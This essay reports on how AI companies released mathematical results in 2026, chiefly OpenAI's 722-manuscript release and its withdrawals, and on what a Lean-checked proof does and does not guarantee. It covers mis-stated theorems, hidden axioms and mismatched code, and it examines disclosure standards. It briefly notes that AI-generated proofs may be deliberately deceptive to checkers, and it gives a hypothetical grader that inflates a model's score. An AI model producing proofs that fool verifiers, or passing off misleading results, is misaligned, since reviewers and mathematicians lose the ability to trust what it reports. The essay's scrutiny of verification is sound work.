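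Hearing that someone's method works is also different from using their proof. A mathematician who learns that a colleague has solved a related problem by forcing knows which method to try, even without seeing the proof. To find out whether anyone at OpenAI had such a hint, an outsider would need the company's internal messages and the instructions its staff gave the agents. A referee with only the paper could not settle the question and, if the paper lists no authors, would not know whom to ask.

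There was little time for outside review. If the agents finished over the weekend, a reviewer would have had at most a day or two before the briefing. OpenAI could have waited, but its competitors were announcing closely related work, and in mathematics most of the credit goes to whoever is first.

### 722 manuscripts, October 6

Four weeks later OpenAI tried a different way of publishing, putting 722 manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share files. It sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians and drew on its recommendations. The group advised on how to release results and did not check the proofs, although a hurried reader of the announcement could think it had.

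The method also took much less computing than in September. Steve Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that a single agent produced most of the results from a single prompt. According to OpenAI, the results took an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot subscription, uses for hard questions.

The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups represent a success rate of about 9%, counting partial results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems (roughly 230) as fully solved and another 27% (roughly 100) as solved in special cases. Progress on the rest was weaker. TechSpot noted that the release touched on three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems without solving any.

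#### What Lean had checked

News reports said 42% of the release had been checked in Lean, but they differed on what that was a share of. Leech and colleagues list the figure among facts about the 372 problems, which would make about 156 solutions. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says OpenAI reported formalizing 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 41.7%. The 719 are what remained of the 722 after the company withdrew three. The 42% is therefore almost certainly the share of manuscripts whose main result had been checked in Lean.

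On October 8, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gave a much lower count of 162 out of 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The French site may have counted before OpenAI added the additional Lean files it had promised. It may also have counted problems rather than manuscripts, since 162 of 372 problems would be 44%.

By any of these counts, most of the manuscripts had no computer-checked proof. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The warning applied to roughly 420 papers. A reader who wanted to use one had to check it, find someone who had, or wait for a Lean version.

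#### The sign error

The first serious problem emerged within a day, on October 7, when OpenAI recorded in its public log of changes to the repository that it was withdrawing three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one of them had a wrong plus or minus sign, which invalidated an argument in that paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three, about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, is dated September 18, so OpenAI seems to have had it for more than two weeks without anyone noticing the fault.

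OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and fixed an outdated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026). A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, would correct errors promptly, and would withdraw any paper it could not fix.

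Post-publication review worked quickly here, whereas journals often take months to retract a paper. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper. Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in cutting-edge mathematics. But the share of papers withdrawn or revised (17, or about 2% of the total) can't serve as an error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the release in a day or two, and errors in unread papers would not have been found.

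Errors can also spread through a release like this one, because some of the papers depend on others. One 62-page manuscript deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The manuscript argues that no algorithm can, but its proof relies on two other new papers in the release. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of holding. A mathematician who checked only the 62 pages would miss the risk from the other two papers.

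#### Mathematicians' reactions

The best-received result, and the first in the collection that many people looked at, concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved. The hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly one half. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved a weaker version in 199 pages, showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done it would win an "instant Fields Medal, no questions asked."

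It was also among the easiest results to trust. OpenAI had proved it in Lean, and another GitHub user repeated the check. Leech and colleagues noted that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the statement Lean checked and the one people care about. But they wrote that no one had yet confirmed, for the release as a whole, that the formal statements matched the original problems.

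Other readers got stuck much earlier. Brendan Hassett of Brown University told The Verge that the write-up he knew most about made little sense on a quick read. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a similar story from Melissa Lee of Monash University. A senior colleague of hers found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

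Such a paper may still be correct, but a competent outside reader would probably have asked for a rewrite. The nine mathematicians did this for the May proof themselves, turning it into four readable pages. OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future releases and said it would pay for workshops on the major results.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), which carried a New York Times report, found that mathematicians were split between excitement and alarm and were particularly worried about graduate students. A student who has spent three years on a problem is often one of the few people able to check a solution to it. After the release, some of those students were unsure whether they still had a thesis topic, which made it a bad time to ask them to referee the work without pay.

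A new group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release of 700 documents at once a display of power and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, reposted the statement, according to 金融界. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) disagreed in *The Mathocalypse*, imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had wanted his new identities. Aaronson is right that research does not need an invitation, and he too wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. The association's complaint about quantity is harder to dismiss, because Ramanujan's letter was only a few pages long and Hardy could work through it with one colleague.

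In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had described its method too vaguely to pass peer review and that nothing was known about the failure rate. The second objection was too strong, since OpenAI had disclosed that it posed about 4,000 problems. The first was fair, but it concerns the system rather than the theorems. Outsiders could test the proofs on the first day but could not reproduce the system that found them, as with AlphaProof in 2024.

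### Three releases in two weeks

On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, proving that the fluid can blow up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes the work as heavily assisted by AI, and both proofs have versions that a computer can check. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their names on the Navier–Stokes result, so other mathematicians have someone to question about it. The result does not settle September's dispute, because it contains no evidence about what OpenAI knew when it started.

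Google DeepMind involved a specialist much earlier. On December 2 it posted two papers in number theory, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts how often different kinds of class group occur. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factors into primes in only one way. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that did the work, and a computer checked the main theorems.

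A mathematician who guides the agents can notice a borrowed idea or a pointless detour while the work is going on. Nobody had that chance with most of OpenAI's October papers, which came from a single prompt. But Pagano took part in the research, so his approval is closer to a co-author's than to an independent reviewer's.

OpenAI released six more papers, dated December 4, that disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. This is a different question from the one Grigori Perelman answered. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched continuously but not smoothly with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the main result in Lean. Specialists can absorb six papers on one conjecture far more easily than 722 papers on 372 problems.

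### Comparing the releases

The table gives the position on December 5, 2026. "None known" leaves open the possibility that a company consulted someone privately.

| Release | Outside readers beforehand | Share computer-checked | Named authors | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unit distance, May 20 | Several, chosen by OpenAI | None known | Nine, on the companion paper | None known; one reader improved the bound |
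| OpenAI, ten results, August 1 | None known | All ten | Unclear | Experts reported missing credits for two results |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September 8 | None known | The proof | "OpenAI" only | None known; dispute over credit |
| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts, October 6 | None known for the proofs | 42% of manuscripts | Unclear | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within days |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 20 | None known | Both proofs | Two, plus Coiculescu on Euler | None known |
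| Google DeepMind, number theory, December 2 | None known; Pagano guided the work | Main theorems | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI, topology, December 4 | None known | Main result | Unclear | None known after one day |

These releases are weak evidence that outside readers prevent the need for corrections. The only release that certainly had outside readers has needed none, but it was a single theorem, while the October release had hundreds of chances for error. The company also decided which results got outside readers, and it chose a famous problem with a solution that people could understand. The December papers have hardly been public long enough for anyone to find a mistake.

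The evidence about credit is a little better. The August and September releases drew complaints about it. Every main result in those releases had passed a computer check, but no outside reader is known to have seen the work first. In May, the outside readers addressed credit in the abstract of their paper. Three cases are very few, and even a well-read referee would not have known about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, but the pattern is what one would expect if outside readers help get credit right.

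Around 420 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proofs. At modest cost, OpenAI could have picked 40 of them at random, sent each to a paid outside specialist a month before publication, and reported every fault the specialists found. Readers could then have estimated how many of the other 380 or so were wrong.

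## What a computer-checked proof leaves for human reviewers

Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code, as did most of the year's other big results. A human reviewer has less to do on these papers, but how much less depends on what Lean has checked.

### How Lean works

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove that computer programs are correct. Mathematicians now use it more than any other language of its kind. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to choose Lean is its library, Mathlib, which already has so much verified mathematics to build on.

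A Lean file contains definitions, such as what a prime number is, along with formal statements that use those definitions and proofs of the statements. This is a complete theorem, adapted from Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

The theorem's name comes before the colon, the statement comes after it, and the proof follows the `:=` sign. Here the proof is one word, `rfl`, which means that the two sides are the same.

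Longer proofs use tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps where a mathematician might write "by algebra". Tactics can have bugs, but according to Lean's reference manual these rarely matter, because every tactic has to produce a fully spelled-out proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects it if the tactic made a mistake. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof.

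When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file and in any files it imports. That is a stronger guarantee than a referee can give, because referees get tired and skip steps. On the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, before anyone could have refereed the paper, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

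If the kernel is wrong, the fault is unlikely to be in its logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the logic is consistent if standard set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply one in that set theory, which would be a major discovery.

Programming errors are more likely. In August 2026, de Moura described a bug in Lean's kernel. A month later, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a checked proof. That fault was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

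The usual defence against kernel bugs is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people, because one bug is unlikely to affect them all. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one such kernel, which can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's original kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends its strictest checks for proofs that might be deliberately deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

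### Disproving Fermat's Last Theorem in one line

Fermat's Last Theorem states that if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Suppose a company now announces that its AI has disproved the theorem and that Lean has accepted the disproof. The file reads:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat_is_false :
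    ¬ ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol `¬` means "it is not true that", `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers. The statement is therefore that the equation has a solution in natural numbers for some *n* above 2. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the last line of the file gives the solution *x* = *y* = *z* = 0 with *n* = 3.

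The proof is valid, but it establishes only that 0 + 0 = 0, because the formal statement left out the condition that *x*, *y* and *z* must be greater than zero. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, uses the same mistake as a warning.

A reader could catch the error by trying the smallest numbers, or by checking each word of the textbook theorem against the code, where "positive" has no counterpart. A reader could also compare the code with Mathlib's statement of the theorem. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, Mathlib's maintainers have checked its formal statements of several famous problems, including this one and the Riemann hypothesis. Adding `x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 →` before the equation repairs the statement, and the kernel then rejects the disproof.

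The opposite mistake, adding conditions that nothing can meet, is harder to spot. If someone required both *n* > 2 and *n* < 2, Lean would accept a one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Testing small numbers would turn up no counterexample, because no number meets both conditions. Reviewers should therefore also ask for one example that meets all the conditions.

The reader of a computer-checked proof has to study only the theorem's statement. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, the code was 13 million lines long. Nobody has to read the code to trust the result, but someone has to run it. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so he finished the check on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

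### When the statement is long

Some statements take far longer to check because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

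He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false. If the library defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, for example, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the system could still prove the theorem if an error made it easier, such as a definition of "simple" that excluded some awkward groups.

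Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to formalize the whole subject would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that relies on it.

A company can also publish Lean code for a theorem other than its paper's main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. By Buzzard's account, OpenAI claimed only that the code in these cases went with the paper, not that it covered the main result. He had no reason to think the other cases would fail a closer check, but by November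 12 nobody had checked them systematically.

Outsiders could do part of this work before release. A Lean tool called comparator tests whether one person's proof establishes exactly the statement that a trusted person has written, with the same definitions. An independent mathematician could write the statement, and the company's AI could supply the proof, which the mathematician would not need to see.

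### Hidden assumptions and the written paper

Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof. The manual's chapter on axioms shows that a single false one is enough to prove that 2 = 5. Readers can type `#print axioms` and a theorem's name to list every axiom its proof depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless. Any other axiom needs an explanation, and an entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.

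That list does not include conditions written into the theorem itself. A proof that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can pass with only the standard axioms, and a press release can then drop the "if". Similar overstatements are easy to make by accident. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the website Artificial Wasteland ran Buzzard's tests on its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

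The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean had checked the theorem but not the original argument.

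Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. They do not say that the paper's lemma is false, but a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere can't rely on the Lean check and has to check the written proof.

They also show that translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it should not worry a number theorist reading a nine-line statement.

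### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians can now use Lean to claim priority in a new way. Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a Lean proof now works as a timestamp. Mathematicians can show that they had a complete proof by a certain date, before writing it up in a form people can follow. Tristan Buckmaster held back one result in September because Lean had not finished checking it.

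A timestamp shows who had a proof and when, but not where the idea came from. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and science, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the discovery process was fair. Much of the Navier–Stokes dispute is about private conversations. Buckmaster says, for example, that two days before the announcement, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed that he write up the result as sole author, leaving out Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Checking the proof in Lean can't establish whether that happened or whether it was fair.

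Published sources are easier to trace, but someone still has to know them. Scientific American reported that the key step in one OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that the company's first press release seemed to omit those papers. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, recognized the ideas and called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

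### Whether anyone understands it

The kernel accepts a proof of `2 = 2` just as it accepts a proof of a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for a century, so people have to judge whether a result matters. They also have to find out why it is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) treats this understanding, along with certainty, as part of the purpose of a proof. In *The Purpose of Proofs*, Fortnow asks whether anyone would be satisfied by a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science, if they could not understand it.

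Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think such proofs are worth very little. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticizing it and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call a repository of "dead logical artifacts".

The events of 2026 count against part of their view, because many mathematicians were confident in the Navier–Stokes result before reading it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, admits that he also believes Lean-verified results, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians also rely on authority for most theorems they cite from journals, since few of them rework every proof they use.

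DeMillo and Lipton's argument about usefulness is stronger. A mathematician who wants to adapt a proof to a new problem needs to know which idea made it work, and the kernel's result doesn't help with that. Still, formalizing a proof doesn't have to mean giving up understanding. Fields Medallist Peter Scholze turned to Lean because he wanted to be sure of one of his own difficult proofs.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

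The Clay Mathematics Institute would not award one of its million-dollar Millennium Prizes just because a computer had checked the proof. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which the institute's board approved in 2018, set three conditions for considering a solution. The solution must have appeared in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute can relax the publication requirement if experts it has chosen think a published solution is likely to be correct.

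If the institute then decides to examine the solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area. The institute pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can share the prize with the people behind them. This could matter to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose approach OpenAI's model used. The rules provide for prizes to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", and do not mention companies. The public will learn the institute's decision but not the committee's findings, because the institute keeps its deliberations private and gives no reasons.

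A blog post does not start the institute's two-year waiting period. Grigori Perelman's preprints did not start it for the Poincaré conjecture either. According to Communications of the ACM, the period began only after two pairs of mathematicians published detailed explanations of the proof in 2007, work that the institute had funded in part. If a suitable journal published one of the 2026 Navier–Stokes proofs in January 2027, the institute normally could not consider it before January 2029.

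The Riemann hypothesis may be the hardest test of the two-year wait. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that a proof had been found and formally verified. Two weeks later, the institute kept its rules. *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the moment one of "enormous historic significance" but said the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Two years is a long time to spend confirming a proof that Lean has already checked. It is less excessive for working out who deserves credit, since the Navier–Stokes dispute is still unresolved after three months.

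### Results that no kernel can check

Most of what AI companies publish is not mathematics, and even a mathematical release includes claims that Lean can't check. A reader who has verified every proof in OpenAI's October release still has to trust the company about how many problems it posed and how much computing it used.

For experiments, benchmark scores and surveys, the nearest equivalent to a Lean check is to release the code and data so that outsiders can repeat the work.

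| Result | Nearest equivalent | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a model | Rerunning the released code on the same model | The company's numbers are repeatable | A badly designed experiment, or runs the company left out |
| Benchmark score | Marking the model's released answers again | The score follows from the answers | Wrong answer keys, or questions the model saw in training |
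| Survey | Reanalysing the released responses | The percentages are right | Leading questions, or people who did not reply |

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 questions. The model gets 800 right, gets 150 wrong and leaves 50 blank, but the marking program counts blanks as correct, so the company reports a score of 85%. Outsiders who run the released program on the released answers will also get 85%, although the true score is 80%. As in the Fermat example, the calculation is valid but the result doesn't mean what readers would assume. Someone has to read the marking program to find the error, and research code often runs to thousands of lines.

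Rerunning a test is also less conclusive than checking a proof with a kernel. Many AI models give different answers each time, so if a second run scores 83%, it may be unclear whether the first score was a mistake or due to chance. Outsiders may be unable to run the test if the company never released the model or has since withdrawn it.

A few benchmarks avoid the problem of marking answers by asking for Lean proofs. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard checks submissions with a tool called comparator, so an invalid proof can't score a point. But its organizers prefer problems with publicly available solutions. A high score could therefore partly reflect a model's exposure to those solutions, and the proofs alone would not show how much.

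## What companies are asked to disclose with a result

When a company publishes a result, readers usually get a finished paper and perhaps some code. To judge the result, they may also need to know how the company got it. Disclosure means publishing that information with the result, including the prompts, the computing cost and the failed attempts. If nobody outside the company reviewed the work before publication, disclosure lets outsiders check some of it later.

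Disclosure only partly substitutes for earlier review. Outside readers check only what they choose to, and they must take many of the facts on trust because the company holds the logs. But a false disclosure at least leaves a written statement that a former employee or a leaked file could contradict.

### What each item can expose

Prompts are the instructions people give a model, and they can contain the hardest part of a proof. A mathematician who types "Look for a counterexample in algebraic number theory" may have supplied the most important idea, while one who types "Is this conjecture true?" has given the model very little help.

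Human help during the work can matter just as much. First Proof, the challenge that OpenAI entered in February, did not allow people to help the models. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted their model and kept no clear transcripts, so outsiders could not tell how much the researchers had contributed. OpenAI later described a technique that would give similar results without human help, but it had tried this on only one of the proofs.

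When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it also published a document in which the model reconstructed how each proof was developed, drawing on reasoning that the company kept private. Willison called this a decent level of transparency but still wanted the prompts. A reconstruction can leave out hints and false starts that a complete log would include.

Tools can change a score as much as a better model would. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, when it could use the programming language Python. Epoch AI tested the same model with its own setup and got 11%, according to the online essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Both figures may be accurate, but a reader who sees only the higher one will expect too much of the model under other conditions.

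If a model's training data overlaps with a test or problem, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, says that OpenAI does not disclose its main sources of public training data. Outsiders therefore can't search those sources for the answer. The First Proof organizers avoided the need for such a search by using problems whose solutions they had never published.

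Overlap also affects credit. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the August results. A list of the papers the model had trained on or looked up could have helped establish whether the model had borrowed the ideas or rediscovered them independently, though it would not have excused the missing citations.

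Conflicts of interest give readers a reason to examine particular evidence more closely. OpenAI paid for 300 of FrontierMath's problems and owns them. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI could also see the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back. Epoch AI now states the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access on the benchmark's page. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but a careful reader would look first at an OpenAI model's score on the 50 problems with hidden solutions.

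Outsiders can sometimes run the test themselves instead of relying on disclosure. In First Proof's February round, companies' opaque internal efforts did far better than their public models, according to Scientific American. For the next round, in June, the organizers ran every query themselves and gave the systems 24 hours instead of a week, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They could do this with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it is a commercial product, but they could not have done it with the models that companies keep to themselves, which have produced most of the famous results of 2026.

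### 372 results from 4,000 problems

OpenAI's model made progress on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it attempted, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). By OpenAI's count, it fully solved about one in 17 of the problems it attempted, so a mathematician who tries the model on a similar problem should expect it to fail. Someone who knew only about the 372 might guess that it usually succeeds.

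Counting the failed attempts also raises the computing time per result. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If every failed attempt took as long, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each result and 51 for each full solution. The real figures could be higher, because a model can stop once it finds a proof, so failed attempts may run longer.

The number of attempts also affects how likely the published proofs are to be right. Suppose a model writes a convincing proof for every problem it tries, and the company's checks catch 99 of every 100 wrong ones. If the company tries 500 problems and publishes 372 proofs, about one of the published proofs will be wrong. If it tries 4,000 and publishes 372, about 37 of them, or a tenth, will be wrong, because the same checks have many more wrong proofs to catch. A Lean proof removes most of this risk,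 which is one reason to ask companies which results have one.

Even the figure of 4,000 is hard to interpret without a list of the problems. Solving 6% of them would be extraordinary if specialists had worked on them for decades, but much less so if nobody had spent an afternoon on them. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it had chosen the problems.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had asked for more openness months before the October release. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated June 2, 2026, grew out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University. A working group of 16 wrote it over the following eight months. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

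The working group complains that companies announce results through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper. It says this practice serves the market's timetable and gives too much credit to the software and too little to the people whose earlier work made the results possible. The group also says the practice encourages the public to treat success at one mathematical task as a measure of a product's general reasoning.

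Most of the recommendations are for mathematicians. Authors should include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, covering language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. They should try to find the sources of an AI system's ideas and say so in the paper when they can't give proper credit. Professional organizations should demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books. The working group accepts press releases and blog posts in a supporting role.

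The working group mentions "external pre-submission review" only briefly, as one of several standards that organizations might set for results obtained with AI. It does not specify who should do the review or when it should be compulsory. The review need only happen before the paper goes to a journal, which could be weeks after the company's press call.

The working group asks very little of companies directly. In its section on commercial AI, it mainly describes how companies use mathematics to advertise and train their models, and acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the same standards as everyone else and let people speak openly about company policy. A company that works without university partners could argue that this request does not apply to it. The group also wants governments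 to regulate the industry and to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman praises the declaration's account of mathematicians' values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to serve those values. That is a reasonable objection to the insistence on peer-reviewed outlets, since Perelman's proof was open, checkable and correct without appearing in a journal. It is a weaker objection to disclosure, because outsiders cannot check a company's work without it.

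### What the advisory group asked for and what OpenAI supplied

A smaller group addressed the companies directly. On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company was working out how to tell mathematicians about the results, with advice from the new group named in the title (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and the mathematician Martin Hairer.

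OpenAI first approached some of AGMAI's members about an external advisory board. These members decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group and invite the others, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members receive no money and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. They are freer than paid consultants, although OpenAI's first approaches probably influenced who joined. They have no power over what any company does with their advice.

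The group published its recommendations on September 29, after more than 600 people had replied to its survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company should follow a longer list of recommendations. The table compares that list with what OpenAI announced a week later.

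| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Described only as an internal model |
| Publish the prompts | None mentioned in the announcement |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted in total |
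| Explain how the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Better citations promised for future releases |
| Write each proof like a traditional paper | Better explanations promised for future releases |
| Formalize proofs where possible and state the status of the others | Lean proofs for 42% of manuscripts, with more promised |
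| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looked for alternatives |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, and let existing non-profits choose which | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised |

The largest gap in disclosure is the model's reasoning, since ten summaries cover at most 3% of the 372 problems. OpenAI has a commercial motive to withhold detailed reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it, but that motive is much weaker for prompts. Publishing the prompts would also have taken little work, since Dent reported that most of the results needed only one prompt.

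OpenAI's progress on citations looks slow, even allowing for the time it takes to search the literature properly for hundreds of problems. The company had only a week to act on the recommendations, and the group had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible. But OpenAI had known about its results for more than a week, and mathematicians had complained about missing citations since August.

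A neutral repository matters because the company can't quietly alter the record of changes kept there. OpenAI logged its withdrawals publicly, and Retraction Watch could link to the log and to each withdrawn paper. That worked well in October, but it depended on the company remaining willing to keep the record.

OpenAI did not agree to stop testing problems on private models, arguing that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists. It said it was working towards a responsible release of this one. Releasing the model would help outside checkers more than anything in the table, because they could give it the same problems and count the failures themselves.

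### Whether disclosure works

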